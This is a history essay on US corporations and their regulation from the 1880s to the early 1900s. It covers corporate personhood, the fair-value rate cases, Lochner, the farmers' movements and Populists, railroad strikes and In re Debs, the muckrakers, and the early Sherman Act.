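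Conkling's case ended without a ruling, but a similar one reached the Court in January 1886. California let most owners subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property but excluded railroads, and the Southern Pacific owed almost $31 million on mortgages. Justice Stephen Field, sitting in the lower court, had ruled that the exclusion denied the railroad equal protection. Santa Clara County wanted only $13,366.53 in tax for 1882.

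The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* on the question of who could assess a railroad's fences. A state board assessed the tracks and roadways of railroads that crossed several counties, but only county officials could assess fences. The board had included fences at $300 a mile, and nobody could work out how much of the total they accounted for. Justice John Marshall Harlan therefore held the whole assessment invalid. He wrote that the Court should not decide the constitutional questions unless it had to, so it left them undecided.

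The published report nevertheless opens with a headnote, a summary by the court reporter, Bancroft Davis, which states that the railroads "are persons" under the equal protection clause. Headnotes have no legal force. Davis relied on a remark by Chief Justice Waite of the U.S. Supreme Court, who told the lawyers before they began that the justices did not wish to hear argument on whether the clause applied to these corporations, because "We are all of opinion that it does." Davis also noted that the opinion had passed over the constitutional questions.

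So the justices apparently agreed that corporations were persons, but they gave no reasons and did not base the judgment on that view. Karlan writes in *Me, Inc* that the Court "casually affirmed" the railroad's argument. Harkins calls the headnote erroneous and argues that Field later made it law. Field did treat corporate personhood as settled in opinions from 1888 and 1889, reasoning that a corporation was only an association of individuals, but the companies lost both cases.

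Corporations owe their rights to more than the reporter's mistake that the popular story credits. Justia's *Due Process of Law* notes that the Court had considered the railroads' objections to the Granger laws in 1877 without questioning whether a corporation could raise them. Winkler also finds that the justices relied less often on corporate personhood than on the idea, used in 1809, that a corporation could assert its members' rights.

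### From milk rates to fair value

Being a legal "person" did little for a railroad as long as judges left rates to legislatures, as Waite had done in *Munn*. The Court began to abandon that position in *Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul Railway v. Minnesota* (1890). Minnesota's commission had ordered the railroad to carry milk to the Twin Cities for 2½ cents a gallon instead of 3. The state's highest court read the statute as making the commission's rates final, so the railroad could not challenge them in court.

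The Supreme Court reversed this by six to three. Justice Samuel Blatchford held that courts must decide whether a rate was reasonable, and that a state that denied the railroad access to its courts took property without due process. Justice Joseph Bradley objected in dissent that the decision practically overruled *Munn*. One could still read the decision as a demand for fair procedure, since the commission had set the rate without a hearing. But in 1894, according to *Fair Return on Fair Value*, the Court struck down rates because they were so low that they virtually took the owners' property. The Texas railroad commission had set those rates under its chairman, John Reagan, the former congressman who had fought for a federal railroad law.

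*Smyth v. Ames* (1898) supplied a test for whether the rates a state set were too low. In 1893 Nebraska had set maximum rates for freight carried within the state. A unanimous Court rejected them and ruled that a regulated company had a constitutional right to a "fair return" on its investment, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *Smyth v. Ames*. Harlan wrote that the return must be on the fair value of the company's property. To find that value, judges should consider what the property had cost to build, what it would cost now, the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, its probable earnings and other matters, giving each whatever weight seemed right.

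Part of this was circular, because a railroad's earnings and share price depend on the rates it may charge, so a court could not use them to work out what those rates should be. The choice between original and present cost caused even more trouble. In *San Diego Land Town Company v. James Jasper*, decided in 1903, for example, a California county board had valued a water company's plant at $350,000. It allowed a 6 percent return, or $21,000, plus $13,442 for running costs, so customers had to pay $34,442 a year. Suppose the plant had originally cost $350,000 and prices had changed since.

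| Basis of valuation | Value | Return at 6% | Running costs | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $350,000 | $21,000 | $13,442 | $34,442 |
| Present cost, after prices rise by half | $525,000 | $31,500 | $13,442 | $44,942 |
| Present cost, after prices fall by a third | $233,333 | $14,000 | $13,442 | $27,442 |

After the rise in prices, customers pay about 30 percent more for the same water from the same pipes. The owners gain even more if they borrowed part of the money. If they had borrowed half of the $350,000 at 5 percent, they would owe their lenders $8,750 a year under any valuation, so the higher valuation would raise the return on their own $175,000 from 7 percent to 13 percent.

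Both sides therefore had good reason to fight over the method. William Jennings Bryan, who argued for Nebraska in *Smyth*, wanted to use present cost, because prices had fallen since the railroads were built and because companies had issued stock worth far more than they had spent. Prices then rose for two decades, and the two sides switched positions, with companies now arguing for present cost. In a 1909 gas case that *Valuation, depreciation and the rate base* quotes, the Court agreed that a company was entitled to the benefit when its property had increased in value.

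The cost of rebuilding an old railroad or gasworks was hypothetical, so each side could hire engineers to argue over it. Federal judges could suspend a rate while the argument went on. Charles Wallace Collins, who studied these cases at the time, thought companies benefited from the delay itself. In *The Corporations and the Twilight Zone*, he estimated that even an unsuccessful appeal to the Supreme Court kept a business free of regulation for two or three years. The delay could be much longer. Illinois ordered lower telephone rates for Chicago in 1923, and the Supreme Court did not finally uphold the order until 1934.

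Companies often lost, however. In the San Diego case, the U.S. Supreme Court did not substitute its own judgment for the board's. It upheld the rates because a "fair-minded board" could have reached the same result. The 1909 decision also upheld New York's limit on gas prices. But the justices could be much stricter with regulators. In 1930 they held that Baltimore's streetcar fares were unconstitutionally low, even though the fares would have earned the company 6.26 percent on the value of its property.

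### *Lochner* and substantive due process

The rate cases depended on a doctrine that lawyers later called substantive due process. Under this doctrine, the guarantee of due process limits what a law may require, as well as the procedure for applying it. Nebraska's legislature had passed its rates in the ordinary way, and the railroads could challenge them in court, but the Supreme Court still found the rates too low.

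Judges extended the doctrine from property to "liberty", which they took to include freedom of contract. In 1895 New York limited bakery employees to ten hours a day and sixty a week. Joseph Lochner, who owned a small bakery in Utica, was convicted of letting a man work longer, and his appeal reached the Supreme Court in 1905. Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for a majority of five, accepted that a state could restrict contracts to protect health or safety. But he did not think baking especially dangerous, and concluded that the law's real purpose was to regulate hours between employers and workers who could look after themselves, which he held the state could not do.

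Harlan, who had written *Smyth*, dissented. He cited medical evidence about flour dust and night work, and argued that where the evidence was open to reasonable dispute, the legislature should decide. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that the Constitution did not adopt any particular economic theory, and that a majority was entitled to pass laws that judges thought foolish.

Lochner was not a corporation, and the Court of this period did not give corporations all the rights it gave individuals. Winkler credits it with setting the first clear limits on corporations' constitutional rights, by protecting their property but not liberties such as free speech. In 1906 it ruled that a corporation could not withhold its books from a grand jury on the ground that they might incriminate it, which mattered a great deal to antitrust prosecutors. Still, large employers benefited when the Court struck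 down minimum wage laws or protected their right to dismiss union members, no matter who had brought the case.

### Two ways of counting

Winkler reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 28 Fourteenth Amendment cases about the rights of Black Americans and 312 about the rights of corporations, which shows how far the amendment had moved from its purpose. *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the total as 604, so just over half the cases concerned corporations and less than 5 percent concerned Black Americans. The figures almost certainly come from Collins's *The Fourteenth amendment and the states* (1912).

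The lawyer Charles Warren (1913) wrote *The progressiveness of the United States Supreme court* to answer reformers who accused the justices of blocking social legislation. He reviewed more than 500 decisions from the previous quarter-century and found that the Court had ruled for the states in the great majority. Only a few of the laws it had struck down concerned working conditions or similar reforms. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, a conservative, presented the article to the Senate in May 1913.

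The two counts are compatible, because corporations could bring most of the cases and still lose most of them. The Los Angeles Review of Books asserts that they won most of theirs, but this is hard to reconcile with Warren's results. The small number of cases about Black Americans also doesn't prove that the Court was mainly to blame for their loss of rights. Brandwein argues that the president and Congress abandoned Black Americans, while the Court had left both ample room to act.

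But Warren's method understates the companies' gains because it gives every decision the same weight. *Smyth* was a single case, but it governed what every state commission could do for the next 46 years. Warren also could not count the rates that commissions never ordered because they expected to lose, or the higher charges that companies collected for months before losing. On this evidence, the Court did not stop states from regulating, but it made regulation slower and more expensive. In rate disputes, this was often worth nearly as much to a company as winning.

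### Principle or service to business?

Critics at the time assumed that the justices were protecting the rich. Since the 1970s, many historians have taken the justices' stated reasons more seriously. Howard Gillman, in *The Constitution Besieged* (1993), argues that they were applying an old American principle against "class legislation", laws that help one group at another's expense without serving the public. Opponents of the special charters that legislatures gave their friends had once used the same principle. It can explain why the Court upheld an eight-hour day for Utah's miners in 1898, since mining was plainly dangerous, but rejected a ten-hour day for bakers in 1905.

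Field is a good test of this view. He was a friend of Leland Stanford, and he took the Central Pacific's side when most of his colleagues upheld the 1878 law on its federal debt. Winkler thinks he valued corporate rights as a defence against socialism. Yet he had voted for the New Orleans butchers against a monopoly, and in 1892 he wrote the opinion that let Illinois take back more than a thousand acres of Chicago's lakebed that the state legislature had given to a railroad. Field seems to have had real principles, and they happened to suit large companies in most of the disputes that reached him. The revisionists are persuasive about motives, but judges who sincerely believed in their rulings still delayed lower rates for shippers when they suspended them.

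### How the doctrines ended

During the Depression, New York tried to rescue its dairy farmers by fixing the price of milk at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a loaf of bread for 18 cents and was fined five dollars. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. Since *Munn*, companies had argued that a state could control prices only in a special class of businesses "affected with a public interest". Justice Owen Roberts wrote that there was no such closed class, and that a state could regulate any business for a reasonable public purpose.

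Freedom of contract lasted three years longer. Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid in Washington State, sued her employer for the difference between her pay and the state's minimum wage for women. In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), the Court ruled for her by five to four and overruled a 1923 decision against minimum wages. Justice Owen Roberts had voted the other way in a similar case less than a year before. If politics moved him at all, President Franklin Roosevelt's landslide re-election in November 1936 is a likelier influence than the president's plan to add justices to the Court, which many people credited. Roosevelt announced the plan shortly before the ruling, but the justices had already voted on the case in December.

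The Supreme Court ended the fair-value rule in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944). The commission had valued the company's property at about $33.7 million, based on its actual cost, while the company argued for $66 million. The Court upheld the commission. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that judges should ask whether the overall result was just and reasonable, and leave the method to the regulator. A company could still challenge a rate as ruinous, but it could no longer overturn one by proving that its property would cost more to replace.

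None of these decisions took away corporations' status as persons. Justice Hugo Black urged the Court to end that status in 1938, but no other justice joined him. The Court later gave corporations liberties that it had refused them in the *Lochner* years, including the right to spend money on elections, which it recognized in *Citizens United* in 2010.

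## What did farmers, workers and journalists achieve?

Farmers and workers had power over companies mainly because they could withhold something the companies needed, such as freight, orders for goods or labour. A railroad could fight a rate law in court for years while still collecting the old rate, but it lost money at once when its crews stopped work or its customers found another way to ship. Journalists had nothing to withhold, so they could affect a company only by changing what readers, voters and officials did.

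### The Grange

Oliver Kelley, a clerk in the federal Department of Agriculture, founded the Grange in 1867 as a secret society to make farm life less lonely. Membership grew quickly when crop prices fell, and reached about 850,000 in 1875. Grangers supported the rate laws that were named after the organization, and also tried to do without middlemen. They pooled their orders for ploughs and sewing machines to get a discount, and opened their own stores and grain elevators. In Iowa they also manufactured harvesters, but lost so much money that the state organization fell into debt. By 1880 the Grange had lost most of its members.

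Pooling their orders gave farmers leverage over a plough maker, because they could buy from another one, but not over a railroad that had no competitor.

### Why credit defeated the Alliance's cooperatives

Southern cotton farmers depended on a lender as well as a railroad. Most had no cash in spring, so a local merchant supplied food, seed and tools on credit and took a lien, or legal claim, on the crop they were about to plant. He charged more for goods bought on credit than for goods bought with cash. The economists Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch calculated that in Georgia in the 1880s the difference equaled about 60 percent annual interest. The farmer had to hand over his cotton in autumn, when everyone else was selling and the price was low. If it didn't cover his debt, he still owed the merchant the balance the next year. A farmer under a crop lien could not withhold his crop, as Pennsylvania's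 oil producers had done with their crude for six weeks to defeat the South Improvement Company.

Charles Macune, who became president of the Texas Farmers' Alliance in 1886, wanted to replace the merchant. He could reach farmers through the Alliance's more than a thousand local lecturers, according to EBSCO's account of his career. Marin-Lamellet, in *Farmers Alliance*, reports that the Texas organization grew from 38,000 members to 225,000 by 1889. Macune set up a statewide exchange in Dallas to sell members' cotton directly to textile buyers in New England and overseas. Farmers without cash would list the supplies they needed and sign a joint note promising to pay after the harvest, secured by the land of the better-off members. The exchange would borrow from banks against these notes to buy the supplies wholesale.

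In 1888 nearly all the banks the exchange approached refused to lend to it. Alliance members suspected that bankers were protecting the merchants, and some probably were. But the notes were also risky, because one bad harvest could ruin all the signers at once, and the exchange had little money of its own. Macune had hoped to raise $500,000 by collecting two dollars from each member, but most had not paid. In June farmers gathered at courthouses across Texas to pledge more. They could not pledge enough, and the exchange closed the following year.

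The Alliance did better against the manufacturers of jute bagging, the coarse cloth that farmers wrapped around cotton bales. These companies had combined in 1888 and raised the price from about 7 cents a yard to as much as 14. KSGenWeb's *Farmers Alliance* records that delegates from across the South met in Birmingham, Alabama, on 15 May 1889 to act jointly against the trust. Farmers wrapped their bales in cotton cloth instead, and the price of jute came down. Each farmer could join the boycott at little cost and without a bank's help.

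Macune concluded that only the federal government could supply enough credit. NCpedia links his sub-treasury plan to the cooperatives' evident failure to overcome the credit system. Under the plan, the government would build warehouses in farming counties, where a farmer could store his crop and borrow up to 80 percent of its value in new paper money at 1 percent interest, then sell when the price rose. On cotton worth $400, he could borrow $320 for a year and pay $3.20 in interest, plus storage. At the Georgia merchants' rate, the interest would have been $192. Opponents said the plan was inflationary and favoured one class, and it died in committee.

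The Alliance's members did not all have the same interests, either. The white organization excluded Black farmers, who formed a separate Colored Farmers' Alliance. In 1891 its leader called a strike of cotton pickers for higher pay. Leonidas Polk, the president of the white Alliance, advised farmers to leave their cotton in the fields rather than pay what the pickers asked. Few pickers struck, and in Lee County, Arkansas, a posse killed about fifteen people. The white farmers who complained of powerful buyers were also employers and used their power over pickers in much the same way.

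### The People's Party

With the sub-treasury plan stuck in Congress, many Alliance members gave up on the two main parties. On 4 July 1892, in Omaha, Nebraska, they and their allies adopted a national platform for the People's Party, or Populists (reprinted in History Matters' *The Omaha Platform*). The delegates wrote that the time had come when railroads "will either own the people or the people must own the railroads", and called for public ownership. They also demanded a graduated income tax, postal savings banks, the sub-treasury plan "or a better system", and unlimited coinage of silver, which would increase the money supply and make debts easier to repay. They put the direct election of senators in a separate list of resolutions, which they said was not part of the platform.

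That November the Populist candidate, James Weaver, won 8.5 percent of the vote and carried Kansas, Colorado, Idaho and Nevada, according to Teaching American History's *The Populist Party Platform and Expression of Sentiments*. It was a strong result for a party in its first national election, but the Populists did badly in the industrial East, and in the South Democratic officials often kept them out of office by fraud.

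In 1896 the Democrats took up free silver and nominated William Jennings Bryan, who later argued for Nebraska before the Supreme Court in *Smyth v. Ames*. The Populists backed Bryan rather than split the silver vote by running their own candidate, although his party did not want public railroads or the sub-treasury plan. The Republican William McKinley beat him by 51 percent to 46.7 percent, according to Milestone Documents' *Populist Party*.

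Corporations gave heavily to McKinley, but Bryan also offered factory workers little, since they would have paid more for food if silver raised prices. New gold discoveries then increased the money supply without silver, farm prices recovered, and much of the party's support disappeared. In the South, Democrats used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from most Black men and many poor white men, which made a second such revolt much harder.

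Several of the party's demands later became law.

| Demand of 1892 | What became of it | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Postal savings banks | Congress created them in 1910 | 18 |
| Graduated income tax | The Supreme Court struck down an income tax in 1895; the Sixteenth Amendment allowed one in 1913 | 21 |
| Direct election of senators | The Seventeenth Amendment required it in 1913 | 21 |
| Government loans on stored crops | The Commodity Credit Corporation began making them in 1933 | 41 |
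| Free coinage of silver | Never adopted | – |
| Public ownership of railroads, telegraph and telephone | Never adopted, apart from temporary government control around the First World War | – |

Farm credit shows how much a demand could change before it became law. The lender Farm Credit's *Texas District* magazine describes how three congressional commissions went to study European methods and members introduced some 70 bills before the Federal Farm Loan Act of 1916. The act supported mortgages on farmland, which helped farmers who owned land but did little for tenants who could borrow only against their crops.

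The demands that succeeded had supporters well beyond the farms and did not take away the railroads' property. Neither main party took up public ownership, which would have ended the companies' control of their lines. The Populists deserve some credit for making the successful ideas respectable, but other people passed the laws, usually in a milder form and about two decades later.

### Strikes before Pullman

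In July 1877 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut wages by 10 percent, its second cut in under a year. Crews in Martinsburg, West Virginia, uncoupled the locomotives and refused to let freight trains leave. The strike spread along the tracks to Pittsburgh, Chicago and St. Louis, although no national union had called it. Local militiamen often sympathized with the strikers, so Pennsylvania sent troops from Philadelphia to Pittsburgh. The troops fired into a crowd and killed about twenty people. Rioters then burned the Pennsylvania Railroad's yards and more than 100 locomotives. President Rutherford Hayes sent federal soldiers to several states. Trains were moving again within about two weeks, and most strikers had won no concessions.

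The stoppage still did enormous damage. The Pennsylvania Railroad was fighting its rate war with Standard Oil that summer, and its losses at Pittsburgh helped push it to surrender in October. Federal judges jailed strikers from bankrupt railroads for contempt of court.

By 1885 the strikers were better organized. That March, shop workers on Jay Gould's southwestern railroads stopped work over a wage cut, and with the public and several state officials on their side, they got their old pay back. That summer Gould settled another dispute with the Knights of Labor, a national organization open to most kinds of workers. The Knights grew from about 100,000 members to more than 700,000 in a year.

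The Knights struck Gould's lines again in March 1886, after the Texas and Pacific dismissed a foreman in Marshall, Texas, for attending a union meeting. Strikers disabled engines to stop freight, and some local Farmers' Alliances sent them food. But this time Gould refused to give way. The locomotive engineers, who had their own union, kept working. The Texas and Pacific was in receivership, so federal marshals could arrest strikers, and the governors of Texas and Missouri sent militia. The Knights called off the strike in May and never recovered. The workers had roughly the same power to stop trains in both years, and the outcomes differed largely because of what the engineers and the authorities did.

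At Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892, Carnegie Steel decided to get rid of the skilled workers' union. Its manager, Henry Clay Frick, locked the men out and hired 300 agents from the Pinkerton detective company, who arrived by river on 6 July. The Populists had called for an end to such private forces two days earlier. At least ten people died in the fighting, and the Pinkertons surrendered. Pennsylvania's governor then sent about 8,000 militiamen, and the company brought in new workers under their protection. Carnegie's other mills kept making steel, and new machinery had already reduced the company's need for skilled men. The union gave up in November. In 1893 Congress responded by forbidding the federal government to hire Pinkertons, but private companies still could.

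### Pullman and *In re Debs*

The Pullman company built sleeping cars and ran them on other companies' trains. It cut wages by 20 percent, according to Schultz and Vile's *In re Debs*, and its workers struck. In June 1894 members of the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, refused to handle Pullman cars anywhere. The union had organized workers in nearly every railroad trade, so engineers could not keep the trains running as easily as they had in 1886. When the railroads dismissed men who refused to switch the cars, other crews walked out in protest, and trains stopped in more than half the country.

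The railroads' best weapon was an injunction, a court order forbidding certain acts. Attorney General Richard Olney, who was still on a railroad's payroll, had government lawyers ask a federal court in Chicago for one on 2 July. The court granted it the same day without hearing the union. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *In re Debs, 158 U.S. 564 (1895)*, note that Illinois's governor objected and that a judge acting alone could punish anyone who disobeyed. The railroad managers called the order "a gatling gun on paper", according to the encyclopedia entry *Debs, In Re 158 U.S. 564 (1895)*. President Grover Cleveland also sent the army to Chicago.

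The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Debs* reproduces the order, which covered 22 named railroads and applied to the union's officers and to "all other persons whomsoever" once they knew of it. The order prohibited wrecking trains and threatening workers, which were already crimes. But it also prohibited using "persuasion" to induce an employee to refuse his duties on interstate trains, so a union officer risked jail for peacefully asking a brakeman not to move a Pullman car. Debs kept sending telegrams to local unions. In December the court that issued the order found him and other leaders guilty of contempt and sentenced them to between three and six months in jail.

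The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentences in May 1895. Justice David Brewer compared a railroad to a river, which a government may clear of anything that blocks traffic. He reasoned that if a state could not obstruct interstate commerce, a group of private people certainly could not. Congress had taken charge of the railroads by passing the Interstate Commerce Act, which gave a commission "large powers of regulation and control". Two years later, in the *Maximum Rate* case, Brewer held that these powers did not include setting rates.

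The union's lawyers argued that contempt proceedings had denied the men a jury. Brewer answered that courts had always been able to enforce their own orders. He also pointed out that if most people in a state supported a blockade, prosecutions there "would be doomed in advance to failure", because local jurors would not convict. This explains why the railroads wanted an injunction, but juries exist partly so that local people can refuse to convict. When the government tried Debs for conspiracy before a jury, the trial stopped after a juror fell ill, and prosecutors dropped the case.

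The order's text is much broader than Brewer's description of it. He insisted that it did not challenge anyone's right to quit work and was meant only to stop forcible obstruction. He was more accurate about the violence, since crowds around Chicago had burned rail cars and blocked tracks, though often in defiance of the union's instructions.

Debs testified that the courts had ended the strike. He said that once the leaders had been arrested and could no longer send telegrams, the men lost heart and went back to work. Brewer quoted this as proof that peaceful legal methods had worked better than force. Debs probably understated the soldiers' role, because some trains were already moving under military guard when marshals first arrested him. Still, the injunction stopped the leaders from coordinating a strike across dozens of railroads, which the army could not do.

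Employers used the Debs injunction as a model for decades. The legal historian William Forbath estimated that American courts issued about 4,300 labour injunctions between 1880 and 1930. Congress tried to restrict them in the Clayton Act of 1914, but the Supreme Court read the restriction narrowly. Teaching American History's *Chapter 18 Urban Growth the Pullman Strike* notes that the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 outlawed injunctions of this kind, 38 years after the Pullman strike.

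### The coal strike of 1902

In May 1902 about 140,000 miners went on strike in the anthracite fields of eastern Pennsylvania. Anthracite is a hard, clean coal that most homes in the eastern cities burned for heat. The railroads that carried it also owned most of the mines, and their spokesman, George Baer, refused to negotiate with the miners' union. By October coal in New York cost several times its usual price and schools were closing for lack of fuel.

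Pennsylvania sent its entire National Guard, about 9,000 men, but the mines still produced little coal. A state law allowed only certified miners with two years' experience to work at the coal face, and nearly all of them were on strike. The companies therefore could not replace them as Carnegie had replaced the Homestead men.

President Theodore Roosevelt called both sides to Washington and, when the owners still refused, prepared to have the army take over and run the mines. The financier J. P. Morgan, who had large interests in the coal railroads, then helped persuade the owners to accept a commission. In March 1903 it awarded the miners a 10 percent raise and shorter hours but did not make the companies recognize the union.

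The miners could cut off coal that millions of voters needed before winter, and Roosevelt chose to pressure the owners. In 1894 the federal government had sided with the railroads within days. Workers could therefore win a great deal when they were hard to replace and the government stayed neutral or supported them, but they seldom had both advantages. A company that could replace its workers with machines would have had even less reason to bargain.

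### From Lloyd to Tarbell

Henry Demarest Lloyd, an editorial writer at the *Chicago Tribune*, attacked Standard Oil in the *Atlantic Monthly* in March 1881. His article, "Story of a Great Monopoly", drew on testimony from a New York legislative inquiry and from lawsuits in Pennsylvania. He joked that Standard had done everything with the Pennsylvania legislature "except refine it". The magazine reprinted the issue several times, but no prosecutor took action against the company as a result. The *Atlantic* had a small, mostly well-educated readership, and Congress did not pass the Sherman Act until 1890.

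Ida Tarbell worked under much better conditions on her history of Standard Oil, which ran in *McClure's Magazine* from November 1902 to October 1904. The magazine sold several hundred thousand copies at ten cents each, and advertisers covered much of its cost. Its owner, Samuel McClure, could give her years to work, and he later estimated that each article cost about $4,000.

Tarbell realized that Congress and the states had been investigating Standard almost since its founding, so thousands of pages of sworn testimony already existed. She and an assistant tracked down court files, legislative hearings and old pamphlets, some very hard to find, and checked one witness against another. Henry Rogers, a senior Standard executive, met her regularly and answered questions. The records of competitors' shipments came from inside the company. A boy whose job was to burn old papers at a Standard office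 noticed the name of his Sunday school teacher, an independent oil dealer, and gave the teacher the sheets. After Tarbell published the records, Rogers stopped seeing her.

Tarbell's work was useful to people with legal powers because it drew on sworn testimony by Standard Oil's own officers, which the company could not easily dismiss. The federal government opened an investigation of the company soon after her series ended.

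The January 1903 issue of *McClure's* carried a chapter of Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, Lincoln Steffens's "The Shame of Minneapolis" and Ray Stannard Baker's "The Right to Work". The University of North Texas describes this issue as the accepted beginning of "muckraking", the reform journalism of the years that followed. The muckrakers were not simply allies of the unions, since Baker's article on the coal strike was sympathetic to miners who had kept working and whom strikers had beaten or driven from their homes.

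### Baker and Phillips

Baker wrote a series on the railroads that ran from November 1905 to March 1906, while Congress debated the Hepburn bill on railroad rates. He sent Roosevelt proofs, and Roosevelt showed him a draft of his message to Congress. In one article Baker described how the railroads had hired a Boston publicity firm, which kept a card file on newspaper editors across the country and supplied them with articles against regulation. Readers often didn't know that the railroads had paid for these articles.

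It is hard to say how much Baker's series contributed to the Hepburn Act. The House had passed a similar bill by a huge majority in February 1905, months before his first article. Any effect was probably on the Senate, which had let the earlier bill die but passed the Hepburn Act in 1906.

The most sensational muckraking targeted senators. In March 1906 *Cosmopolitan*, owned by the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst, began publishing David Graham Phillips's "The Treason of the Senate". Phillips accused about twenty senators of serving corporations instead of the public. Some of his facts were solid. New York's insurance inquiry had revealed, for instance, that Chauncey Depew, a senator from the state, had taken $20,000 a year from an insurance company. But Phillips, a novelist, often treated a senator's wealth or friendships as proof of treason, and he had far less documentary evidence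 than Tarbell.

The Seventeenth Amendment followed seven years later. The movement for direct election of senators would very likely have succeeded without Phillips's articles, though they made the Senate's defenders uncomfortable and he often gets some of the credit. The House had voted for direct election several times since 1893, but the Senate had refused to act. The states found ways around the Senate, and by 1912 more than half of them let voters express a choice that legislators were expected to follow. Many senators therefore already owed their seats to voters and had little to lose from the change. A scandal over bribery in the 1909 election of William Lorimer of Illinois added to the pressure.

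### Did muckraking change votes in Congress?

Dyck, Moss and Zingales tried to answer this with voting records in *Media versus Special Interests* (2013). They start from the economist Anthony Downs's idea of rational ignorance. Suppose a bill on freight rates would save each of a million households two dollars a year and cost ten railroads $200,000 each. Hardly any household has a good reason to study the bill, but every railroad has one to hire a lobbyist. A magazine can change this because it makes money by telling a good story. People buy it for entertainment and learn about freight rates along the way, and their representative then has to worry about how he votes.

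The three economists examined how representatives and senators voted on regulation in the early twentieth century, and found that muckraking magazines had affected those votes. The economists call the media only a partial counterbalance to small, well-organized groups. The finding fits the history, but the magazines' effect is hard to isolate. People who already wanted reform were more likely to read about it, and their representatives might have voted for it anyway. Roosevelt was also campaigning for some of the same laws.

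Modern votes allow a cleaner test of whether public attention restrains legislators. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2020) examines 425 House votes between 2005 and 2014. When donors and constituents wanted different things, members were more likely to side with the donors, and this tendency was significantly stronger when other news had distracted the public from politics. Members' own views are unlikely to explain the difference, since the news had nothing to do with the bills. This makes it more plausible that public attention restrained legislators in 1906 too, though it cannot show by how much.

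Law and Libecap find that some producers wanted the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 to hurt competitors and that reformers wanted safer products, while the muckraking press and its allies in government did much to determine when it passed. They also treat the journalists as an interest group, since exposés sold magazines. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin compared newspaper coverage of Crédit Mobilier in the 1870s with coverage of Teapot Dome, an oil-lease scandal of the 1920s, and found much less bias and charged language in the later reports. They suggest that a more informative press was one reason corruption declined after the Gilded Age, but they offer this only as a reasonable hypothesis, because many other things changed in those fifty years.

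### Why muckraking faded

Roosevelt gave the muckrakers their name in a speech on 14 April 1906, shortly after Phillips's series began. He compared them to a character in *The Pilgrim's Progress* who looks only at the filth on the floor. Allegheny College's *The Rise of McClure's* notes that he meant the name as an insult and that historians have since used it more neutrally. The speech made it easier to dismiss careful reporters along with careless ones. A few weeks later Tarbell, Steffens and Baker left *McClure's* after a quarrel with its owner and took over another magazine.

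Money was a more lasting problem. An investigation like Tarbell's was expensive, and a sensational article based on old clippings could sell just as well for a while. As more magazines copied the style, readers grew tired of it. Some editors blamed business pressure. Benjamin Hampton said banks cut off his magazine's credit in 1911 because he had published an attack on the New Haven railroad. He may have been right, but magazines that depended on loans and advertising could also fail without a plot against them. McClure lost control of his magazine to his creditors that same year.

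Companies also learned to deal with reporters. In 1906 the anthracite mine owners, who had handled the press badly in 1902, hired the publicist Ivy Lee. He sent newspapers prompt statements under the owners' names and offered to help reporters check the facts. By then Congress had acted on railroad rates, food and drugs, and many readers felt the worst abuses had been dealt with. After 1914 the war in Europe became the main front-page news.

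## How was Standard Oil broken up, and what did that change?

When Ida Tarbell finished her series on Standard Oil in October 1904, the federal government had never used its fourteen-year-old antitrust law against the company. More than a dozen states had passed antitrust laws before the federal one, according to Lamoreaux's *The Problem of Bigness* (2019). But state officials sued less often once the trusts began turning themselves into New Jersey holding companies, and pressure grew on the federal government to act.

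### The Sherman Act's slow start

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 made illegal "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrained trade among the states. Section 2 made it a crime to monopolize or try to monopolize any part of that trade. Section 1 required an agreement between at least two parties, while section 2 could apply to one company acting alone. Offenders faced up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. The government could also ask a court to stop the offence, and anyone injured by the offence could sue for three times the damage.

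Congress did not define "restraint of trade" or "monopolize" in the Sherman Act, so judges had to. It also gave the Department of Justice no money specifically for antitrust work until 1903. Before Theodore Roosevelt became president in September 1901, the government had brought only 18 cases under the act, several of them against unions. The Chicago court that jailed Eugene Debs had relied partly on the act.

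The first case to reach the Supreme Court was *United States v. E.C. Knight* (1895). In 1892 the American Sugar Refining Company had bought four Philadelphia refineries, which gave it 98 percent of the country's sugar refining, according to Gordon's *Knight Company, E. C., United States v. 156 U.S. 1 (1895)*. The government wanted the purchases cancelled. Chief Justice Melville Fuller was willing to assume that the company had a monopoly of refining, but he held that Congress could regulate only commerce among the states, and that "Commerce succeeds to manufacture, and is not a part of it." He wrote that refining sugar in Pennsylvania affected interstate trade only indirectly, and that if an indirect effect were enough, Congress could take over the regulation of almost every business from the states. Seven justices agreed with him.

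Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, asked what good it did a Missouri buyer to be able to order sugar from Pennsylvania if one company owned every refinery there and set the price. He thought no single state could deal with such a company. Fuller's worry was more reasonable than it now sounds because, as Lamoreaux explains, the states lost their authority over any subject that fell under the federal commerce power. A broad ruling might have ended suits like the one Ohio had won against Standard Oil in 1892. But Standard kept its companies together after that suit, which supports Harlan's view.

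The government also argued its case badly. According to the notes in *Supreme Court Case*, an abridged edition of the opinions, Attorney General Richard Olney neglected to show how closely refining was tied to sales in other states. Olney later wrote that he had expected to lose and had chosen not to prosecute other cases "under a law I believed to be no good".

### Did the law cause the merger wave?

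The Supreme Court was much stricter with cartels than with mergers. In 1897 it ruled five to four that 18 western railroads could not set their rates together, even if the rates were reasonable. In 1899 it ruled against six makers of iron pipe, who had agreed which of them would win each city's contract while the others submitted higher bids for show. An agreement about sales was commerce, so *Knight* did not protect it. But if the six pipe makers merged, they would resemble the sugar refiners, who had only bought factories. They merged that year, along with several competitors.

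Many others did the same. Between about 1895 and 1904, some 1,800 companies merged into nearly 160 combinations. By Lamoreaux's conservative estimate, about a third of the combinations began with more than 70 percent of their market, and half with more than 40 percent.

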